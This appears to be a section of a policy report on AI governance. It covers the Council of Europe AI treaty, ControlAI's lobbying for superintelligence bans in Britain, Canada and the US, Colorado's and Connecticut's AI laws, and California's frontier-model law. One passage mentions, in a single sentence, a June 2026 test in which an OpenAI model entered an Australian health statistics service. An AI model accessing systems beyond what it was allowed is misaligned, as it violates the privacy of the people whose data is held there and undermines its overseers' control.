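An exemption for activities "related to" national security covers more than one for activities "necessary" to protect it. Suppose an intelligence agency buys software that recognises faces in a crowd. Under the Assembly's wording, the government would have needed to show that protecting national security required the purchase, whereas under the final wording the purchase only has to be related to national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption. That is slightly too strong, because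 the treaty still generally covers ordinary policing, as well as systems with both security and civilian uses when they are used for civilian purposes.

Assembly members called the treaty's arrangement for private companies a "significant loophole" and urged member states to declare that they would apply the treaty to companies in full. The Assembly did not propose an amendment, presumably because reopening the compromise would have put American support at risk. By October 2026, three parties or signatories had made declarations about companies. Norway and the EU promised full application, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. Norway did what the Assembly had asked, but there is no sign that it did so because of the Assembly, and the European Commission had wanted to cover companies from the start.

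The opinion came too late. The negotiators had already finished when the Assembly voted, and accepting its changes would have meant reopening negotiations among the 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries.

Lobbying during the negotiations worked better. Hoxtell credits campaign groups with the requirement to assess AI's impact on human rights and the reference to international law in the national security clause, although governments also kept these groups out of the drafting group. Ævarsdóttir's comments at the plenaries may have had similar effects, but it is hard to trace any wording to them.

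### What the treaty requires

The treaty's obligations fall on governments. If a public housing office uses an AI system to rank applicants, the government must make sure that the office documents the system, that a rejected applicant can get enough information to contest the decision, and that she can complain to a competent authority. The government must also have measures to identify, monitor and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An independent body must oversee compliance with these obligations, and the government must report to the other parties within two years of joining. If a private landlord used the same software, the applicant's protection would depend on which option her government had declared.

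Many governments could comply with the treaty without passing a new law. It requires them to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so existing rules on privacy or discrimination may be enough. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights. The treaty has no court and imposes no fines, and parties that disagree about its meaning are supposed to negotiate.

Very little of the treaty concerns frontier models. It has no separate category for them, sets no computing-power threshold, and does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control. Yet the drafters name the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, as one of their inspirations. Under the most relevant clause, parties are to require testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate".

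The treaty does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The June 2026 test in which an OpenAI model entered an Australian health statistics service might fall under that exception, since health data is private. But the treaty would not have helped, because neither the United States nor Australia is a party to it.

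Article 25 may prove more useful. It requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research and in the private sector. In principle, governments could build on it to warn each other about dangerous models, as the United States and China have agreed to do through their incident channel. But the article sets no deadline or criteria for such warnings. The treaty also excludes military matters, so it doesn't cover the questions about nuclear weapons and military AI that Chinese and American presidents discussed in Lima and Shenzhen.

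### Twenty-one signatures, one ratification

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories: 15 member states of the Council of Europe, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

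The treaty needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so it counts towards the five but not the three. After the fifth ratification, three months must pass, and the treaty then comes into force on the first day of the following month. If four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it could not come into force before 1 April 2027. Until it is in force, the treaty binds nobody and stays just short of level 3.

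A two-year wait is not unusual. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which Hoxtell cites as a model because it has stayed relevant for decades, also needed five ratifications. It opened for signature in November 2001 and came into force in July 2004.

The list of likely ratifiers is more worrying. The negotiators weakened the rules on companies largely to get the United States to sign, and Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under Trump. The EU's ratification changes little for companies in the EU, because the AI Act already binds them. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations, so they can join only once the treaty is in force, and only if the ministers invite them with the consent of every party.

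Supporters of the treaty hope it will spread to countries with few AI rules of their own. At a meeting of legislators in May 2025, Lugangira, the Tanzanian rapporteur of the IPU's resolution, said technology companies follow the EU's AI Act in Europe but abandon the same good behaviour in Africa. No African country has signed the treaty so far.

Digital Watch's *Opening Plenary* (2025) reports that speakers at that meeting, held in the Assembly's chamber, also urged national parliaments to ratify. National legislators have the most power over a treaty at ratification, since in many countries they can approve it, block it or press a slow government to submit it. Seventeen months later, no state had ratified the treaty.

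Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of individual legislators, encourages states to join treaties and other frameworks on subjects including weapons, cybercrime and AI governance. It appears to have campaigned little in public for the Framework Convention. In May 2026 its *Use your voice*, a list of appeals for legislators to sign, included calls on deep-sea mining and the International Criminal Court but none on the AI treaty. The network may have lobbied privately, but the only ratification so far followed a June 2025 proposal by the European Commission, and there is no sign that the network played a part in it.

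## Lawmakers' campaigns to prohibit superintelligence in Britain, Canada and the United States

The push to prohibit superintelligence came from outside parliaments. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, briefs legislators one at a time in Britain, Canada, the United States and Germany and asks for their public support. In September 2026, one of its British supporters introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and two members of the US Congress also proposed a ban. Neither proposal has become law.

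### How ControlAI recruits legislators

García Martínez, a ControlAI adviser, describes the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Usually two staff members meet a legislator, explain why developers can't reliably control their systems, and ask the legislator to add their name to a short statement. She held more than 150 such meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody else had yet taken the risk. Once there were 40 or 50 supporters, they began introducing their colleagues.

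Early on, MPs and their staff told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept it. In the British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, signatories also say that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. The statement does not call for a ban. Hannah Blythyn, one of the two Welsh delegates at the IPU's Kuala Lumpur conference, signed it.

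The fullest figures come from lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a forum post with two authors. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. The figures for different countries measure quite different commitments:

| Date | Country | Lawmakers | What they had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Britain | More than 70 | Attended a briefing |
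| December 2025 | Britain | More than 100 | Signed the statement |
| 5 May 2026 | Britain | 125 | Signed the statement |
| Spring 2026 | Canada | 100 | Met ControlAI |
| Spring 2026 | United States | 18 members of Congress | Met ControlAI |
| September 2026 | Britain | More than 70 | Signed a letter supporting a ban |

Of the 125 British signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the count, so some of those 32 may no longer be legislators.

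The campaign gained signatures more slowly after December 2025, although García Martínez wrote in February 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". It had gained about eight a month on average up to December, when TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* cited a Guardian report of more than 100 signatures. From then until May it gained about five a month. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the total at "more than 125". Growth may have slowed because the most receptive legislators signed first, or because ControlAI turned its attention to the bill.

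According to lgonza, ControlAI, with about three staff working on Parliament, still recruited faster than most of eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took five and a half years to reach 246 parliamentarians. But Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which demanded a climate law in 2005, won the signatures of 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, compared with about 46, or 7%, for ControlAI. Within 18 months, the government had announced a climate bill.

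### Alex Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, first tried to amend a government bill on cybersecurity. In March 2026, with ControlAI's help, he proposed letting ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI model in an emergency. The Commons evidently did not adopt this "kill switch", because in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* Sobel later encouraged the Lords to take it forward.

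On 8 September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the bill and published its text the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the threat a system poses to the state, whereas most definitions compare a machine's abilities with those of humans. The bill covers an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It would therefore allow a system that outdid every human scientist but could not defeat these authorities, and might prohibit a much narrower system that could disable the police.

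A developer may not know whether a system meets this definition until it exists, and by then a ban on building it has failed. The draft therefore also regulates "precursors", the steps that might lead to such a system.

| Precursor | What it covers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power | Designated suppliers record who uses it and for what; all suppliers report suspected offences |
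| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without real human direction | Developers take precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid material improvements |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Criminal offence |

Individuals who deliberately or recklessly develop superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Inspectors could enter laboratories and test models without letting the company record the tests.

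The ban on automated research would be easier to evade than it looks. A London laboratory that let AI agents choose experiments and train new models overnight would commit an offence if nobody had approved the agents' plans before each important stage. If a researcher approved the plans in advance, the work would apparently be legal, even if she barely read them. In the part on dangerous skills, the drafters specified that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count, but they left this condition out of the part on automated research. The clause on fines for ignoring the precautions also refers to the wrong subsection. A government that wanted such a law would have to redraft the text.

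The draft would also require the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence worldwide, hold a ministerial meeting with other countries at least twice a year, and report annually to Parliament. The first report would have to set out the government's negotiating objectives.

### What happens to a bill without government support

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, under which a backbench MP makes a short speech in favour of a new law and asks permission to introduce it. Getting permission puts a bill at level 2, a formal proposal, but most such bills go no further. The Commons sets aside only about 13 Fridays in each session for bills from individual members, and MPs who won a ballot get priority. A bill further down the list may receive no debate, and if time runs out, a single MP can block it by calling "object".

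Even a bill that reaches debate can run out of time if opponents keep talking. To force a vote, its supporters need at least 100 MPs, more than twice as many as had signed ControlAI's statement by May. Any bill that has not passed by the end of the session lapses. An earlier private member's bill, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025), had its first reading in the Lords in March 2025 but never received a second.

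Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November 2026, and there is no sign that it has advanced. But a sponsor can still use a bill like this to put forward a complete text and make ministers say publicly whether they support it.

### The letter and the government's answers

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

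Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter, which ControlAI published, is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures, because its signatories endorsed the bill itself.

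On the same day, Zac Goldsmith, one of the signatories, submitted a written question about talks with other governments on superintelligence. Lord Wood of Anfield answered for the Foreign Office on 28 September. He said that Britain worked closely with its partners to understand AI's risks, and cited the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, and an international network of testing bodies that Britain chairs. He did not mention a treaty or the G20.

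The government had taken much the same line before the bill. In a written answer of 3 December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, called superintelligence uncertain but said the possibility "must be taken seriously". The following month a minister told the Lords that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In February the government promised to legislate "where necessary" (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*, 2026). A month after Sobel's speech, Breese found the government still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

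### Canada and the United States

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and lgonza credits this work with several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. By June 2026 Canadian lawmakers were campaigning for a treaty and wanted Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime, a phrase Ronald Reagan made famous in nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union. For AI, this would presumably let each country inspect the others' large computing centres. The campaign remains at level 1 because hearings can inform legislators but don't commit the government to negotiate.

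In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

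Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is vague, since machines already outperform people at many mental tasks and a court would have to decide how many are enough. The second is closer to the British test but much harder to meet, because it requires a threat to all of humanity rather than to one country's authorities.

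Employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on weaker rules. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. American legislators from both parties have also sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act. Like Sobel's amendment, it deals with shutting down dangerous systems and would not prohibit building them.

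### Can a national ban prepare a treaty?

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed ControlAI's statement, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. A country that has already accepted a restriction can ask others to accept it without looking hypocritical. It would also have experience of inspecting laboratories, which any treaty would need. Sobel concedes that his bill may not deliver an international agreement on its own, but says it would force the government to confront the threat.

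Supporters also have a precedent for a country setting a limit before the technology arrives and seeing others adopt it. In January 2026, Baroness Harding reminded the Lords of the Warnock committee, whose 1984 report proposed that scientists should not keep human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Three days later, in a debate on a moratorium, a peer recalled that this limit had helped set an international standard long before anyone could keep an embryo alive for that long (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026).

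The analogy is weakest on enforcement, because anyone can count 14 days but there is no comparable measure of how close an AI system is to superintelligence. ControlAI proposes regulating the precursors instead. Computing power can be measured, but dangerous skills are harder to measure. Companies train models to find security flaws in order to fix them, and the same training may make the models better at breaking in. The draft leaves the minister to decide which precautions are enough and how to measure an improvement. Those decisions would largely determine whether the law stopped only the most dangerous work or much ordinary AI development as well.

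A British ban also would not bind American or Chinese laboratories, because the draft exempts work carried out wholly abroad. Most of the leading developers are outside Britain, and Luciana Berger, a peer leading the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that the country was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". The ban would still affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, because it covers any work that takes place in substantial part in Britain. But Google could move that part elsewhere.

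Browne replies that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. If he is right, governments are not in a prisoner's dilemma over superintelligence, because a country that built it would endanger itself first. The argument works only if governments believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that expects to control it will see a decisive advantage in building it. Britain's own ministers say that experts dispute whether superintelligence is even possible. A national ban could help governments that already accept the danger to cooperate, but it would do little to persuade the others.

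Signing a statement takes little effort, and signatories may want different things. Berger told Ahmed that success for her would mean serious investment in British AI as well as formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with "guardrails". García Martínez considers a public signature valuable because anyone can check it and colleagues may follow. Sobel's case gives her view some support. He signed the statement, then proposed an amendment, which other signatories co-sponsored, and later a bill. Friends of the Earth's campaign also relied on easily given signatures and ended in a climate law, but most of the Commons supported it and the government took up its demand.

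### Whether any government moved

There is no evidence that these campaigns have changed any government's laws, budget or negotiating position. Britain refused the ban, Canada has not adopted the treaty demand as policy, and the US bill has not passed. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing also does not limit what anyone may build.

If the British campaign has had any effect, it is most likely the government's interest in narrower measures. Ministers mentioned these on the day the bill appeared, after nearly two years of lobbying by ControlAI. But the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI disclosed in July, gave ministers a strong separate reason to look at national security. It is just as hard to tell whether the campaign influenced Burnham's decision to let the AI minister attend cabinet. ControlAI's statement also called for binding regulation, which the government had already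 promised but still has not introduced.

### Who coordinates the campaigns

Legislators cooperate within each country. Sobel found co-sponsors in three parties for his amendment, and Sanders planned a briefing on AI's dangers for colleagues from both parties, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. ControlAI does most of the visible coordination across borders. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the group says it is working with legislators in other countries to introduce similar bans. The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* was evidently copied from the Canadian one, because a sentence about protecting Germans is followed by one beginning "Canada should negotiate".

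The British and American bills have different definitions, penalties and institutions, so they don't look like copies of one model law. ControlAI may have encouraged both, but the American bill shows no clear trace of the British draft. Legislators in the three countries belong to the same campaign, but there is no sign that they negotiated a common text or promised to introduce their proposals together. It is unclear how much contact they would keep if ControlAI stopped organising the campaign.

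A bill can be legitimate even if an outside group helped draft it. Legislators have few staff, and companies lobby too. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, who were easier to reach but could not commit the government to anything.

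## A working group of US state legislators and Colorado's AI law

The bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States had the same aim but little wording in common. US state legislators have tried harder to make their AI bills match. In 2023 some of them formed the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group to agree on concepts and definitions. In May 2024 a bill by one of its members became law in Colorado, the first state to put broad restrictions on private companies' use of AI, according to the National Law Review. Colorado replaced the law two years later, before any company had to comply with it.

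The law dealt with discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, not with catastrophic risk. It is useful here as a test of whether legislators working together across borders can produce matching binding rules, and whether such rules last.

### Membership and purpose

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, discussed his plan for the group in May 2023, and more than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting that September. By October 2024 the group had more than 200 lawmakers from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. They made up about 3% of the country's state legislators.

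The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a Washington think tank usually called FPF, convened the group. Maroney chaired its steering committee, which consisted of seven Democrats, three Republicans and an official from California's privacy agency. Outside experts spoke at some sessions, and other sessions were only for lawmakers and their staff. FPF said that over 90% of its funding came from the private sector and that it had received no grants for its work with the group.

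The idea came from earlier efforts to pass state privacy laws, when technology companies complained about a "patchwork" of different rules. A company selling hiring software in 20 states could face 20 definitions of a high-risk AI system and need a lawyer's opinion on each. Maroney wanted states to agree on common definitions early but still tailor their bills to local needs.

Like the IPU, the group could not bind its members. In a December 2024 open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, 62 lawmakers from 32 states announced plans for draft model bills but said that no member would be endorsing another's model. Members could, however, introduce and vote for bills in their own states, which gave them a much shorter route from discussion to law than IPU delegates in Kuala Lumpur had.

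### What the Colorado law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or are a substantial factor in making one. Such a decision significantly affects whether or on what terms a person gets education, work, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help.

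Suppose a hospital in Denver buys software that scores job applicants. The software company is the "developer" and the hospital is the "deployer". The company would have had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of race, age, disability or another protected characteristic. It would have had to give the hospital documents describing the software's training data and limitations, and how the company had tested it for bias. If the company's tests showed the software had probably discriminated against applicants, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its other known customers.

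The hospital would have had more to do, including running a risk-management programme and completing an impact assessment, which it would have had to repeat every year and after any substantial modification of the software. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software before making a decision. A rejected applicant would have been able to learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with a human reviewing the appeal where technically feasible. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the programme and the assessment, but they would still have owed applicants the notices and the appeal.

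Only the attorney general could enforce the law. If a company had taken all the required steps, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

Very little of this would have constrained developers of frontier models. The law left companies free to research and test AI before release. It would have classed a model as high-risk only if someone used it for a purpose such as screening tenants, regardless of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

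### How closely the bills matched

Maroney prepared his own bill with the group's help and was about to release it in February 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024). Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic senator on the steering committee, sponsored Colorado's bill. It was introduced on 10 April and the governor signed it on 17 May, according to Tech Policy Press' *Colorado Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Virginia's member of the steering committee was Michelle Maldonado, and the state's legislators passed a related bill in early 2025.

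The table compares the committee version of Maroney's bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with the Colorado law and passages of the Virginia bill. The Virginia passages come from Hyperdimensional's *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, a critical newsletter article from February 2025.

| | Connecticut, 2024 | Colorado, 2024 | Virginia, 2025 |
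|---|---|---|---|
| First item in the deployer's impact assessment | The system's purpose, intended uses, deployment context and benefits | The same, in almost identical words | The same, in almost identical words |
| What the deployer reports about discrimination | Steps taken to "eliminate" the risk | Steps taken to "mitigate" the risk | Steps taken to "mitigate" the risk, "to the extent feasible" |
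| Exception for a "narrow procedural task" | None in the definition of high-risk AI | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Passed the Senate but not the House | Signed, then replaced before it took effect | Vetoed |

The Connecticut and Colorado texts also define an AI system in nearly the same words, but this is weak evidence of a link because both definitions are close to the OECD's, which the Council of Europe's negotiators also used. Other matches are harder to explain without copying. Both texts name the same 12 protected characteristics, including reproductive health and limited proficiency in English. Both say that private clubs closed to the public cannot commit algorithmic discrimination. Their impact assessments contain the same seven items in the same order.

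The two states still differed on an important definition. Connecticut's committee text applied to systems that companies had developed and marketed, or modified, to be a "controlling factor" in a decision, whereas Colorado's threshold was a "substantial factor". If a manager at the Denver hospital read the software's scores and then chose for herself, Colorado's law would probably have applied, but Connecticut's committee text might not have. The Connecticut Senate amended Maroney's bill again in April 2024, which may have narrowed the gap.

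The timing and traceable links are strong evidence that the group shaped the text of Colorado's law. Maroney's bill came first, Pluribus News calls it the model for Colorado's law, and both sponsors sat on the steering committee. Miller (2024), in *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation*, called the law the group's most successful result so far.

It is less certain that Colorado needed the group to pass a law. Rodriguez could have copied Connecticut's published bill without attending a meeting. Colorado had also restricted insurers' use of discriminatory algorithms in 2021, so its legislators were already interested in the problem. But the bill went from introduction to signature in only 37 days, and having a text that legislators in other states had already worked through must have helped.

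### How the Connecticut and Virginia bills ended

Maroney's bill passed the Connecticut Senate by 24 votes to 12 on 24 April 2024, with Democrats in favour and Republicans against, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024). The last action that FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, lists for the bill is its placement on the House calendar the next day.

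Maroney tried again in 2025, but this bill failed too. In April it still required reasonable care, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025). The office's analysis of a later version shows that by mid-May the Senate had amended the bill to focus on telling people about AI decisions and letting them correct data and appeal. Maroney's amendment, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), defined algorithmic discrimination much as Colorado did, so Connecticut was by then borrowing back wording that had started there.

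Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed the bill in March 2025. CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* reports that business groups had objected to the burden on small companies, while some consumer organisations that supported the bill's aim denounced its loopholes. That month, Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican on the steering committee, cut most of the original provisions from his own AI bill.

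### Who was steering whom

By early 2025 the similarity between the bills had become an argument against them. Hyperdimensional argued that FPF's role was largely to bring European technology regulation into American legislatures. It listed ten states considering bills much like Colorado's and noted that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced one, often with identical passages. But it conceded that nobody could say who had "led" the drafting.

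The EU did influence Colorado's law. Its exception for AI that detects "decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns" repeats the EU's AI Act word for word. According to Miller, EU officials gave the group several presentations, and Rodriguez explained his reasoning as "the EU is doing it, so we can do it". This looks like ordinary borrowing, which the legislators discussed in public. Colorado also left out much of the Act, including its outright bans on some uses of AI and its coverage of policing. CSIS compared the Virginia bill with the Act in detail and found that the differences hugely outweighed the similarities.

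FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, replied in February 2025 that lawmakers drove the agenda and that FPF had been a "neutral facilitator". He said it had played no part in Capriglione's bill, which Capriglione had written with a conservative Texas think tank. His reply is convincing for Texas, but elsewhere FPF was more than a host. In a 2024 report on state AI bills, FPF wrote that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". Advising legislators is still very different from controlling them, and the differences between the bills suggest that each sponsor made their own choices.

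Criticism also came from people who wanted stronger regulation. A news report excerpted in R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants* describes consumer groups' complaint that companies could avoid the requirements through "sufficient human review", even if the reviewer simply approved the software's recommendation. Workday, a maker of hiring software that faced a discrimination lawsuit, endorsed the group's efforts. In January 2025 the Consumer Federation of America warned the group about overbroad exemptions and asked for a right for individuals to sue (*CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers*, 2025).

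FPF withdrew on 25 February 2025, saying that it did not want misperceptions about the group to damage its non-partisan reputation. Six weeks later, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded records of FPF's meetings and asked how far federal grants had influenced its work in the states (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). Cruz cited no evidence that the grants had paid for the group. He had a point about secrecy, because FPF had refused to name members outside the steering committee. The open letter identified 62 lawmakers, but well over 100 other members remained unnamed, so their constituents could not know they belonged.

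The group kept working after it lost its convener. In May 2025 members were preparing a letter opposing a proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). A centre at Princeton University then took over as convener, at least according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training.

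### How Colorado's law came apart

When Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law in 2024, he told legislators he had reservations and urged them to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. A state task force spent months on the problem. According to Hyperdimensional, the task force reported in January 2025 that there was agreement on some minor changes but "firm disagreement" about the two central issues: what counts as a substantial factor and how far the duty of care should go.

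Attempts to amend the law failed in the regular 2025 session, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Later that year, legislators postponed the law's effective date to 30 June 2026.

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that named Colorado's. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to have the Colorado law declared unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the case, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then said he would not enforce the original law that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

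On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which Rodriguez also sponsored. The bill followed the recommendations of a bipartisan legislative committee, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that it had broad support from both parties.

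The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. It still requires informing people and keeping records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The Denver hospital would still have to tell applicants about its software, but it would no longer have to assess every year whether the software discriminates.

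Federal pressure probably did not start the retreat, since the governor's objections, the deadlock in the task force and the postponement all came before Trump's order. The order and the lawsuit made it harder to leave the old law in place, and may explain why legislators who could not agree in 2025 reached agreement in 2026. Matching laws in other states might have protected Colorado by giving companies less reason to single it out, but no other state had enacted one.

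The 2024 law was on the books for two years but never took effect, so, like the Council of Europe's treaty, it stopped just short of level 3, a binding rule. Its replacement should reach that level on 1 January 2027. In November 2026, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that as the starting date, although companies were asking for more time. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months after the attorney general publishes the final rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Weiser's office offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

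### What Colorado and Connecticut have in common now

Connecticut finally enacted an AI law a few weeks after Colorado's rewrite. The law covers automated decisions, chatbots and, in a separate part, frontier-model developers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law Covering Employment, Healthcare and Online Safety* (2026). Its rules on automated decisions are much narrower than those Maroney proposed in 2024. They apply only to employment, require disclosure but not risk assessments, and do not mention algorithmic discrimination (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026).

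The two laws share some wording. Colorado's applies when software "materially influences" a decision, and Connecticut's when its output is a substantial factor used to make or "materially influence" one, according to Mondaq. Maroney and Rodriguez may have coordinated this, since they had worked together for years and revised their bills in the same spring. But the shift towards disclosure extended beyond their group. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, had already found in *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2025) that state legislatures were moving towards targeted rules focused on transparency. An employer that hires in both states will still face two timetables, because Connecticut's employment rules cover only systems deployed from 1 October 2027, nine months after Colorado's law takes effect.

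## How California's frontier AI law spread to New York and Illinois

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, and no other state enacted one like it, but two states have followed California's law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. By July, New York and Illinois had enacted laws that reuse most of its text. California's law is therefore a binding rule (level 3) that other governments have adopted (level 5). It is much less clear whether it has changed what companies do or had any influence outside the United States.

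### From a veto to three laws

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, had first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols before training began, including a way to shut the whole system down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a company whose model injured or killed someone could have owed 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

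Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. But he did not want to leave the subject to Congress, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" as long as it rested on evidence.

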